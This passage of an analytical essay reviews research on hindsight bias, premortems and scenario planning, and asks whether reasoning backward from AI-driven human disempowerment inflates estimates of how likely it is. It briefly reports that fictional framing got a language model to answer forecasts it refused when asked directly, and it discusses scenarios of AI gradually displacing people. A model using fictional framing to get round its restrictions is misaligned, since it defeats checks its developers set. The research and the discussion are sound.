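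The coin example also shows why this evidence is only indirect. Slovic and Fischhoff asked how likely a result was to be repeated, which is like asking about the second toss. Someone who reasons back from disempowerment and then asks how likely it is wants to know about the first. Supposing that the first toss lands heads is no reason to move from 75%, so a person who then answers 83% for that toss has forgotten to drop the supposition. This is the mistake to worry about in backward scenario reasoning, and asking about repetition can't reveal it.

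In the second study of *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues repeated the first of Slovic and Fischhoff's three experiments in a new sample of 608 people. The average effect was d = 0.40, about the same as the average in the older reviews of hindsight bias. Chen and colleagues call this hindsight bias in prospective judgments, but the judgments were prospective only because they concerned future repetitions. The people who showed the bias believed that the first result was real rather than imagined.

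The 0.20 difference between this 0.40 and the 0.60 that Chen and colleagues found when they repeated Fischhoff's second experiment doesn't measure the effect of supposing, because one study asked how likely a past outcome had been and the other asked about future repetitions. Comparing knowing with supposing doesn't isolate the effect of supposing either, since both groups had a particular result in mind. Supposing could have had a large effect or none, as long as knowing had a larger one.

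Part of the difference may come from what people pay attention to. Slovic and Fischhoff reported that the effect shrank, but did not disappear, when people had to consider how the research could otherwise have turned out. People asked to "suppose" a result are already reminded that others are possible, while people who simply hear the result may never think about them. If so, the advantage of supposing over knowing could fade in a long exercise, though this is a guess based on very short ones. Someone who has spent an afternoon tracing routes to one end state may no longer have the others in mind.

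The experiments by Munnich and colleagues, described earlier, included a comparison closer to backward scenario reasoning. Some people explained a result knowing it was real, and others explained it without knowing whether it was. The two groups' ratings of how likely the result was to repeat differed significantly only for a finding about changing one's answers in a test. Students who knew that result was real gave it 3.19 out of 5, while those who did not know gave it 2.64.

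Explaining a possible result may raise people's confidence in it almost as much as knowing that it happened. The football study fits this idea, since explaining a hypothetical win raised its judged probability almost as much as reporting an outcome did in Fischhoff's first experiment. But the two studies used different events and scales.

The results of Munnich and colleagues have other explanations too. Explaining an alternative result may have lowered the confidence of the group that knew the answer, in which case the other group had not really caught up. The groups were also small. If they were equal in size, each had about 37 people in the first sample and 55 in the second. Comparing two groups of that size would miss a true effect of d = 0.40 roughly half the time.

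### Whether it matters that the event is in the past

Backward scenario reasoning moves an event into the past and treats it as certain. Either change could affect people's judgment, and the two are easy to confuse because past events are usually settled.

Fischhoff dealt with the first in a footnote to the 1975 paper. The students who read no ending still knew that the war between the British and the Gurkhas was long over, so they may already have been thinking like people who knew the result. In that case, the experiment would have underestimated the bias. Fischhoff replied by citing the five experiments mentioned earlier, in which the time setting made no difference. The footnote has no figures, so a small effect is still possible.

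On this evidence, an exercise may make disempowerment seem more likely if it tells participants that people have lost control of their governments and asks them to explain it. Opening with "It is now 2050" shouldn't have that effect by itself.

Time does affect other judgments that go into a scenario. In one study by Burns, Caruso and Bartels, 472 people imagined a game for money in which another player chose between a selfish, a fair and a generous die. Some imagined the game as past and others as still to come. From this and related studies, the researchers concluded that people see the same act as more intentional if it lies in the future. Explanations may change as well. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, a 1992 paper, asked people to imagine succeeding or failing in the past, present or future, and separately collected students' explanations of their own exam results at different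 times. It concluded that the causes people give shift with time in their stability, meaning whether they are lasting, such as ability, or temporary, such as luck.

Both results could be indirectly relevant to probability, though neither is about it. In the experiments on battles, a general cause such as discipline made an outcome seem more inevitable than a freak storm did. If looking back from 2050 leads people to describe less deliberate wrongdoing and more steady drift, those causes might make disempowerment seem more likely, even though the date has no effect by itself.

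### The claim that prospective hindsight is 30% better

In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington tested the effects of time and certainty separately, in the study that Klein cites in support of the premortem. They asked people to explain an event as either past or future, and as either certain or only possible. Only certainty made a difference. People who treated the event as certain wrote longer explanations, and a larger share of their reasons described specific events rather than general conditions. Collins reports in *The premortem* that these people gave about 30% more reasons.

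Klein described the result differently, writing that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. The study doesn't support the word "correctly" because, as Collins points out, Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons. The 30% is an increase in how many reasons people gave. Klein also defines prospective hindsight as imagining that an event has already occurred, which leaves out that certainty produced the effect.

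Adding reasons to a list can raise or lower the share that are right. Suppose a team gives ten reasons why a project might fail, and five would prove right. With 30% more reasons, the team has thirteen. The share that are right rises from 50% to 62% if all three extra reasons are right, and falls to 38% if none are. The 1989 result is compatible with both. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to compare the reasons people wrote down before an event with the causes established afterwards.

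The difference may not matter much for Klein's purposes, since a project manager can quickly discard a bad reason. It matters more if people then judge how likely the event is. On the availability account, a longer list of reasons should make the event seem more likely even if the reasons are bad, because people remember thinking of many.

But more reasons don't always have that effect. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students to list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure, before a real exam or just after learning their grades. Thinking of 3 ways to succeed had much the same effect as thinking of 12 ways to fail. Most people can easily think of three ways to fail an exam, but they struggle by the ninth or tenth and seem to take that difficulty as a sign that failure isn't very likely.

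Someone who writes down more reasons because more come to mind presumably doesn't feel this strain. But a facilitator who demands twenty separate routes to disempowerment might cause a lot of it, and participants could end the session less worried than they began. So the 30% figure doesn't establish whether people's probabilities would rise or fall.

Sanna and Schwarz gave the same explanation for students' confidence before an exam and their hindsight bias after it: both depend on the content of thoughts and how easily they come to mind. This is some reason to expect known and assumed outcomes to affect people in similar ways. But the experiment doesn't test an assumed outcome directly, because the students waiting for their exam, like ordinary forecasters, did not know their result and nobody asked them to treat one as settled.

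### Making the facts fit

An older report, Fischhoff's *Hindsight* (1974), suggests why an assumption might be enough to change how people see the evidence. It describes Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer serving a life sentence in Oregon. Bowles had been a model prisoner, and in 1974 the penitentiary let him out on an overnight pass meant to help convicts keep in touch with the outside world, but he absconded. A local newspaper then wrote that his record, in prison and out, showed that he could not be trusted. If he had come back the next morning, people would have interpreted his good behaviour in prison quite differently.

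The students who read about the war in Nepal were just as flexible in their reasoning. When Fischhoff asked for their reasons, some cited the American experience in Vietnam or current events in the Middle East, and students made such comparisons whichever ending they had read. A comparison that can support any ending doesn't help predict which one will occur, though each student may have found it convincing.

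Fischhoff's main account, described earlier, is that people make sense of an outcome by fitting it into what they know, after which the outcome seems to follow from the facts. The 1974 report adds that the order could be reversed. People may first feel that whatever happened was bound to happen, and then rearrange what they know to fit that feeling. Fischhoff thought both processes might occur.

The two accounts differ on how much effect assuming an outcome should have, although Fischhoff didn't discuss them in those terms. If the feeling that the outcome was bound to happen comes first, an assumption should have little effect, because people have no reason to feel that way about an escape they are only imagining. If people make sense of the outcome first, assuming it could have nearly as much effect as knowing it. For example, if the warden had assumed before signing the pass that Bowles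 would run, and had asked why, the good behaviour would have needed an explanation. The obvious one is that Bowles was biding his time, and the warden might have found that reading hard to put aside when making the real decision.

The football research gives some support to the idea that making sense comes first. In the 1983 study, explaining a hypothetical win biased what people remembered, even though they knew the game had not taken place. But this shows an effect on which facts come to mind, not that facts change their meaning, as they did for the newspaper in Oregon.

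People might still find it easier to undo an assumption than to forget a fact. The abstract of *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* attributes the bias to people not realising how much observing an event has changed their view of the world. Someone who assumes disempowerment hasn't observed it, knows exactly when the assumption began, and can write down their estimate before making it.

Knowing that an outcome is only assumed may not stop it from affecting people's judgment. In Fischhoff's second experiment, the students knew they had to ignore a single sentence at the end of a short passage, and on average they still failed to do so. The firefighter experiments are perhaps closer to the case of an assumption, because the students kept believing the theory they had built on their evidence after learning that the evidence was fictitious. But those students had accepted the evidence as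 real while they were writing, whereas a participant in a scenario exercise never accepts the assumed outcome as real.

### Language models and stories set after the event

Researchers can ask a language model the same question a hundred times, with and without pretending that the event is over. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, did this in mid-2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now outdated. Both models' training data ended in September 2021, so Pham and Cunningham could ask about events in 2022 and check the answers. Some prompts asked directly for a prediction, while others asked for a scene, set after the event, in which a character recounts what happened.

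GPT-4 was far better at naming the winners of the acting prizes at the 2022 Academy Awards when asked for stories than when asked directly. In the stories, it named Will Smith as best actor in all 100 attempts and Jessica Chastain as best actress in 42. When asked directly, it often did worse than random guessing. It did not name the right winner for best picture in the stories.

The results on the economy show that little of this is due to looking back. When the story had Jerome Powell, then head of the American central bank, review the past year in a speech, the monthly inflation figures were on average comparable to what consumers had expected in a well-known survey, but further from actual inflation. When an unnamed economics professor reviewed the same months in a lecture, the figures were rarely right. Both characters looked back on events as settled, so the identity of the speaker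 must have mattered. Adding the true information that Russia had invaded Ukraine made Powell's figures less accurate.

The stories can't be fairly compared with direct prediction here, because the model refused to predict inflation or unemployment when asked outright. Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had restricted such predictions and that fiction got around the restriction. If so, the stories may have helped by getting the model to answer at all, and people have no such restriction to get around.

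The study also measured how often the model gave the right answer, not the probability it would have given that answer. A model that names the same actor in all 100 attempts has settled on one possibility, which helps if that actor wins but would look like creeping determinism if the actor loses. To learn whether assuming an outcome distorts a model's judgment, researchers would need to collect probabilities for many questions, assume a randomly chosen answer to each, and check whether the probabilities rose more often than the outcomes justified.

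### Which parts of hindsight bias carry over

An assumed outcome produces at least some of the sense of inevitability that a known one does. People give an outcome a higher probability after explaining it as a hypothetical, as they do after learning that it happened, and a convincing cause seems to matter in both cases. But people who only assume an outcome don't get the extra confidence that comes from believing it is real.

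The feeling of having known all along has no obvious counterpart when an outcome is only assumed, because nothing has happened yet for anyone to have known. But in a weaker version of the effect, people who have traced a route from the present to disempowerment may think the early signs are obvious and harshly judge those who missed them. In Fischhoff's third experiment, students who had read an ending overestimated how likely uninformed students had found it. Whether people who have only assumed an ending do the same is an open question.

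It is also unclear whether assuming an outcome distorts people's memory of their earlier forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth found that people misremembered their forecasts about Nixon's trips once they believed they knew what had happened. Suppose someone puts the probability of disempowerment at 5%, spends a day working back from it, and a month later puts it at 10%. They may remember starting at 8%, and so underestimate how much the exercise changed their estimate. Organisers can easily guard against this by keeping the first answers.

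An experiment using the war in Nepal could measure the effect of assuming an outcome without explaining it. One group would read that the British won, a second would assume for ten minutes that they had won, and a third would read no ending. Half of each of the first two groups would also write an explanation of the British victory, and the second group would be told that its assumption was arbitrary. All three groups would then estimate the probability of each of the four outcomes. If the second group's estimates for a British victory were higher than the third group's only among people who had written an explanation, planners could go on assuming end states freely and concentrate on the effects of explaining them.

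## What do premortems and scenario exercises do to people's probabilities?

Premortems make people less confident that a plan will work, and scenario exercises can make every future people consider seem more likely. In the best-known test, political experts who thought through several futures for Canada then gave them probabilities that totalled 158%. It is much less clear whether these exercises make people's estimates more accurate, because most researchers measured confidence without checking it against results.

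### How far premortems lower confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, asked 178 university students in five conditions to assess a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined that the plan had failed and explained why, while others listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. The researchers attributed this to the premortem making people treat failure as certain and concentrate on the reasons for it.

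The students then suggested ways to improve the plan, and confidence recovered most among those who had done the premortem. The initial drop in confidence was therefore larger than the effect of the whole exercise. A group that lists the causes of human disempowerment without going on to discuss how to prevent it would stop at the point where these students were least confident.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) compared the effects of imagining failure and imagining success. Fifty-three students assessed a university's plan to respond to a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed and explained why, some did the same for complete success, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most after the premortem (d = 0.81), and only the premortem group differed reliably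 from the unrelated-task group.

If the explanation effect were the only influence, explaining success should have raised the students' confidence. Perhaps it didn't because a plan already explains how things will go well, so the students had little to add. If so, a premortem works partly as a counterexplanation, supplying the reasons for failure that the plan leaves out. But with fewer than 20 students in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest rise. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no difference between doing a premortem alone and doing one in a group, but it was also too small to rule one out.

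*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports the largest trials, with 2,345 people, of whom 937 predicted basketball playoffs, 708 predicted fantasy football results, 615 set themselves health goals and 85 solved anagrams. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining a good result. People who did a premortem also blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely than the others to act to improve their results.

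### Better calibration or only more worry?

People's confidence usually doesn't match their accuracy. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of the things they call 80% likely would turn out to be true. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) cites a review of several hundred studies in which people were overconfident by 15 percentage points on average, for example 70% sure but right only 55% of the time.

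For people like that, an exercise that lowered confidence by 15 points would be ideal. One that lowered it by 30 would leave them at 40%, just as far from the truth as before. Any drop would make someone who started at 55% less accurate. The Behavioural Insights Team describes an example, a 2024 study by Kelly and Mandel in which calibration training helped overconfident intelligence analysts but made underconfident ones even less confident on some tasks.

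The premortem trials don't show which of these cases is typical. Nobody carried out the flu plan or the password plan, so there is no success rate to compare with the students' confidence. The basketball and football predictions had real results, but Gandhi and colleagues report the effects on confidence, blame and action, not on accuracy. Being less confident in a plan means giving failure a higher probability, so these results could simply be the explanation effect in a setting where people welcome it.

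There is better evidence that premortems help people find risks. Collins describes a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams also identified more of the serious risks that the original project had missed. The 1989 study of prospective hindsight counted reasons without checking them, and this experiment partly fills that gap. But 101 people make only 17 to 25 teams, or about ten for each method.

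Premortems may also improve performance. In *Improving Planning*, a 2017 thesis by Peabody, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, using a premortem for half the exercises and the standard military method for the rest. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and showed less fixation, without taking longer. Results were mixed when the thesis used a stricter comparison, a method in which people consider the worst case. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons for failure among 72 people working on an engineering task, but the premortem produced more among 82 people assessing a complex and unfamiliar plan.

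People can identify a risk in a premortem without acting on it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams that did a premortem early in a year-long project to make a computer game. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons they gave, but few teams simplified their designs.

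### Experts and the break-up of Canada

A project manager can use a list of risks without trusting anyone's estimate of how likely the project is to fail. Scenario consultants say they reduce clients' overconfidence by having them imagine a wide range of futures and write a full story about what could lead to each. In work that appeared in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts do this for the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy, and tested the effect on their probability estimates.

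The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results for Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for the Canadian futures added up to 158%. Dividing each estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100% and turn a 30% chance into 19%. Support theory, described earlier, suggests that the experts focused on each future in turn and neglected the alternatives. Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow reported similar inflation when experts considered other ways the Cuban missile crisis could have ended.

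The experts had started near 100%, so simply asking them about several futures can't easily account for the excess. The exercise probably caused it.

It also made the experts' forecasts less accurate, because they raised the probabilities of events that did not happen. This part of the evidence is weaker because it depends on what happened in two cases. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, and a small shift in votes might have made some of the raised estimates look accurate, though the total of 158% would still have been a mistake.

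Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory, and "foxes", who are more open-minded and draw on many ideas. Foxes are generally the better forecasters, but in this exercise the foxes who specialised in the subject inflated their probabilities most. Hedgehogs inflated theirs less because they dismissed the stranger scenarios, much as football fans resisted explaining a win by their rivals. The specialist foxes presumably knew enough to make each story convincing and were willing to take it seriously.

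### Why added detail makes a story more convincing

In one of the stories that Tetlock uses as an illustration, Quebec secedes and the rest of Canada fragments. The provinces on the Atlantic coast cling to Ontario, while Alberta considers closer ties with the United States. Every added event makes the story easier to picture, but also less likely to come true in full. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Quebec has a 10% chance of seceding. If it does, there is a 30% chance that the rest of the country fragments, and if that happens too, a 50% chance that Alberta turns to the United States. The chance that all three happen is:

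0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5%

Someone who thinks the whole story is more likely than Quebec's secession alone commits the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two events more likely to occur together than one of them is to occur at all. It is an error because Quebec secedes in every future in which the whole story comes true. People make it because the details show how the country could break up, which the bare statement doesn't. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn in *The Rise of the Futurists* that stories about AI will seem more likely the more events they contain. That would apply to a long, detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* (2025).

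A reader can raise an estimate after reading a detailed story without committing the conjunction fallacy. For example, someone who had never thought about Alberta might reasonably raise the probability that Canada breaks up from 5% to 6% after reading a story about Alberta. They would commit the fallacy only if they gave the whole story a probability above 6%.

Schoemaker (1993), a study of scenario planning, suggested that scenarios exploit errors such as the conjunction fallacy to counteract overconfidence. A manager who is sure that the market will stay as it is may ignore a bare warning but take a vivid story seriously. But the two errors need not be the same size, and for people who weren't overconfident to begin with, the story only adds an error.

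### One scenario or several

Schoemaker also tested whether scenarios make people less sure of their forecasts. Business students forecast quantities that mattered to an issue they had chosen, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, they widened their ranges. Wider ranges are usually an improvement, because overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow. But *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) points out that the study had no control group. The students might have widened their ranges on a second attempt anyway.

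Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found that reading scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts. The 186 psychology students in the study read one scenario, two scenarios or, in the control group, none, and then forecast something such as Chicago's murder rate or the world's population over the next fifty years. Reading two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than reading one.

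Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results differ because only one of the studies had a control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects. But the results may not conflict. Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek found an increase in how confident people said they were. Kuhn and Sniezek treated the two as separate, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect people's uncertainty about the quantities. Someone can widen a range because a scenario has shown them new possibilities, and also feel surer of the forecast because they understand the subject better.

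Organisers who pair a story about disempowerment with a hopeful one can't assume that the two will balance each other. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, a study of best-case and worst-case scenarios, found that people who saw both made more extreme forecasts based on the scenario they were using, and were more confident in them. But Wicke, Dhami and colleagues (2019), in *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, describe a 2017 study in which a second scenario could pull forecasts too far in its direction.

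### Are scenarios forecasts?

Scenario planners can reply that much of this evidence is irrelevant to their work, because scenarios are meant to widen people's attention and carry no probabilities. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) distinguishes forecasters, who assign probabilities to particular events, from scenario planners, who imagine several futures to give people what the futurist Herman Kahn called "ersatz experience" of situations with no precedent. *Scenarios Overview*, the Pennsylvania organisation Team PA's introduction to a set of scenarios, likewise tells readers that the aim is not to decide which future is the most plausible, and that the most useful question is what to do if a given future arrives.

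This is a good defence when some course of action works well in every scenario. Otherwise, someone has to judge how likely the scenarios are. If a port could spend $10 million on a terminal that would earn $50 million in one scenario and nothing in the others, the terminal is worth building only if that scenario has a probability above 20%. If the planner doesn't give a probability, the port's managers have to supply their own, perhaps without noticing.

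Phadnis and colleagues ran workshops that suggest people do this. American transport agencies invited experts, many of them executives or senior public planners, to advise on real investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. The experts gave their advice before the workshop. The researchers then randomly divided them among three or four scenarios, with a similar mix of professions in each group. Each group spent the first part of the day on its scenario and then gave advice again.

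The second questionnaire was the same as the first and asked whether the agency should make each investment, not whether the investment would be useful in the scenario. Even so, experts became more favourable to investments that did well in their own scenario and less favourable to those that did badly. Scenarios were assigned at random, so an expert's assignment was no evidence about which future was coming. The simplest explanation is that experts gave more weight to the future they had just spent hours discussing, though some may have learned something about the investments themselves, such as a use they had overlooked.

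In the afternoon, the experts heard about all the scenarios and gave their advice a third time. In the first workshop, 55% of the judgments differed from those made before the workshop, either in the advice itself or in the expert's confidence in it. In the second workshop, 69% differed. Average confidence hardly changed, however, because rises and falls in individual experts' confidence largely cancelled out. In the second workshop, it was 0.811 beforehand and 0.814 afterwards. The experts also came to prefer more flexible investments, as scenario planners hope they will.

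People who write scenarios may slip into forecasting as well. Wicke and colleagues asked 40 Turkish students to write scenarios about what could follow if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. They didn't ask for forecasts, but the students' first scenarios contained up to 17 each. Turkey made such a decision a few weeks later, and on average 45% of the forecasts came true within six months. This is weaker evidence than that from the workshops, because the researchers counted statements that something "might" happen as forecasts, and a student who writes that unemployment might rise hasn't said how likely that is.

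Montgomery and Nelson argue that governments create the same problem when they commission scenarios on particular threats, because officials then see those threats as more likely. They cite the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios produced in 1960 by RAND, an American research institute, began with a surprise attack on the United States, even though such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for one meant keeping weapons ready to launch at once, which made an accidental war more likely. This is a historical argument, not an experiment, but it shows how scenarios can influence decisions without anyone writing down a probability.

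### Plausibility and probability in climate scenarios

The dispute continues in work on climate change, where banks and regulators use scenarios to prepare for conditions with no historical parallel. In *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* (August 2026), Pendleton, Pritchard and colleagues argue that many of these scenarios fail for the opposite reason to the one that worried Tetlock. They say institutions have detailed models of dangerous futures but don't act on them, partly because nobody can picture what the models describe. They therefore want planners to turn numbers into sequences of events that people can imagine, discuss and rehearse.

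They call a future plausible to the degree that people can imagine it, tell it as a story, share it and accept it as a basis for action. They treat probability as a separate matter and consider it essential for formal appraisal. They acknowledge that a future can be easy to imagine without being well supported by evidence, and that repetition can make it seem coherent. Their recommended safeguards include labelling which parts of a scenario come from evidence and which from imagination, and keeping alternative chains of events in view.

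The paper draws the distinction clearly, but it is a theoretical framework and doesn't test whether people can maintain it. The older results give reason to doubt that they can. When Tetlock's experts made several futures more plausible in roughly this sense, the probabilities they gave those futures rose too. With climate scenarios, though, people may start with probabilities that are too low. If a bank has been treating a serious flood as practically impossible, a vivid scenario could bring its estimate closer to the truth.

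Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose using scenarios together with explicit probabilities, so that policymakers would have a range of possible futures and regular updates on which of them is becoming more likely. Wicke and colleagues describe forecasting research in which training that combined the two improved accuracy. The training taught people to imagine new futures and to keep the probabilities of competing outcomes from adding up to more than 100%.

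## Does reasoning back from human disempowerment inflate belief in it?

Reasoning back from human disempowerment probably makes it seem somewhat more likely to people who are new to the idea, but nobody appears to have tested this directly. In the two closest studies, people heard or read arguments that AI is dangerous, and their average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe rose by about 6 percentage points in one study and 1 in the other. Neither study had a comparison group that was given no argument. The best-known case for disempowerment relies mostly on forward reasoning, so it doesn't depend on the backward method.

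### How the case for disempowerment is made

Kulveit and colleagues reason forward for most of their paper. They start from the claim that social systems such as economies and states serve people partly because the systems need people, and ask what would follow if AI removed that need. They add that where these systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.

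The evidence for these claims comes from the present and the past, so a reader can weigh it without assuming that disempowerment will happen. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Governments that live on oil revenue show what can happen when a state needs its citizens less. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its population, and automated forces might remove that limit.

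Kulveit and colleagues reason in the other direction when they describe the most extreme outcomes. They start with an end state, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, and then list ways it could come about. AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, or supply chains that people depend on might disappear because serving machines pays better. The paper treats states that turn against their citizens in much the same way. Someone who has just read these lists has several explanations of the outcome fresh in mind, and in the experiments on explaining, this raised people's estimates.

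Kulveit and colleagues also discuss some reasons for doubt. One is the objection that a healthy system could restrain the others, for instance if governments taxed AI profits and shared out the money. They reply that people would then depend on the state for income just when the state no longer depended on their taxes.

They give no probability of their own, so any number a reader has in mind after finishing the paper comes mostly from the reader. They call the risk "substantial" and say humans would "likely" end up disempowered, but the second claim assumes that these social systems have already drifted away from what people want.

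### Published probabilities

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80% when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025. By "doom" he meant a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed. His main reason is competition. He thinks every kind of animal has had to evolve into something alien to its ancestors or die out, and that by default something more competitive will replace humans too. He admitted he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't live indefinitely on a small share of a vast machine economy, and called his own analysis amateur.

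Surveys have produced lower figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues with the answers of an audience at Harvard. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (AI Impacts, 2024) reports informal polls of the American public. The table compares these figures with Duvenaud's estimate and with Andrew Critch's, which Kulveit and colleagues quote.

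| Who answered | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, average 16.2% |
| American public, 2024 | Very advanced AI, if developed, causes extinction or substantial disempowerment | Median 11%, average 24% |
| Harvard audience before the event, 2026 | As for the researchers, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median 40–60%, average 50.5% |
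| Andrew Critch | Humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction | 50% |
| David Duvenaud | Almost everything he values has been destroyed by 2100 | 70–80% |

None of these is an estimate of human disempowerment alone. The surveys combine it with extinction, and Critch counts only the cases that end in extinction. Duvenaud includes sudden takeovers by AI, and his figure depends heavily on what he counts as bad. He said it would be only 5 or 10% if he valued a future of flourishing competition even without humans in it. So two people who expect the same events could give probabilities 60 points apart.

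The Harvard figure is a conditional probability, because the question told people to assume that nobody would do much to restrain AI companies. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% in that case and 10% if governments step in, and thinks the two cases are equally likely. Their overall estimate is then 35%.

The explanation effect is much too small to account for the differences in the table. The researchers' median of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, and the middle of Duvenaud's range to odds of 3 to 1, 57 times as high. In the football study, explaining a win multiplied its estimated odds by less than 2. Years of thinking about one outcome might have a larger effect than a short writing task, though nobody has measured that. Duvenaud's stated reasoning runs forward, but even if he had worked backward from doom, most of the gap would have to come from different questions,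 values and evidence.

### People who heard or read the arguments

AI Impacts, a research group, ran four polls with about 570 people. Participants estimated the probability of extinction or disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main poll, of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time even if the arguments had no effect.

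One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, claiming only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. People who answered with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice, and those who chose from a set of ranges started with lower estimates. With this much noise, a shift of 1.3 points is barely distinguishable from no change.

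The first poll gave a clearer result in the opposite direction. It listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who became less worried still said they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. These were separate polls, not randomly assigned groups, but a split of 21 to 7 would be unusual by chance. A short argument seems to have less influence than whether counterarguments appear next to it.

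Kestin and Soares found a larger shift at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose from seven ranges of probability. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3.

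| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern resembles the football study, in which people with settled opinions hardly changed them. The drop in the experts' estimates means little, since it comes from two people. But the trend across all the groups was strong, and the groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more.

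The survey had no control group, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some people may have felt they ought to sound more worried after a talk about extinction, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk didn't convince them, the average rise is too high. The audience had also chosen to attend and was far more worried at the start than the AI researchers in the 2023 survey.

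Even a perfectly controlled version would not have tested backward reasoning, because the audience heard someone else's case, along with information that may have justified a higher estimate. The football fans and neutral students had to invent their own explanations from the same material everyone else had read. The Harvard audience also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.80 among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject. In the football study, explaining a win changed people's predictions but not their stated confidence. Hearing a persuasive speaker may give people a feeling of understanding that a short writing task doesn't.

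Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

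In two of the experiments, the headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That would be 6 or 7 percentage points if the ends of the scale stood for 0% and 100%. But the question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the problem, so someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity but won't might give a high rating. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings on that scale rose by 0.31 points, or about 3% of its length, and the rise was no longer significant once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they had run.

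Reading about catastrophe did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. This doesn't count against the idea that focusing on one outcome makes people neglect the alternatives, because present harms and a catastrophe can both happen. The alternatives to disempowerment are futures in which people keep their influence, and readers could neglect those while still worrying about misinformation.

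### People who wrote themselves into the story

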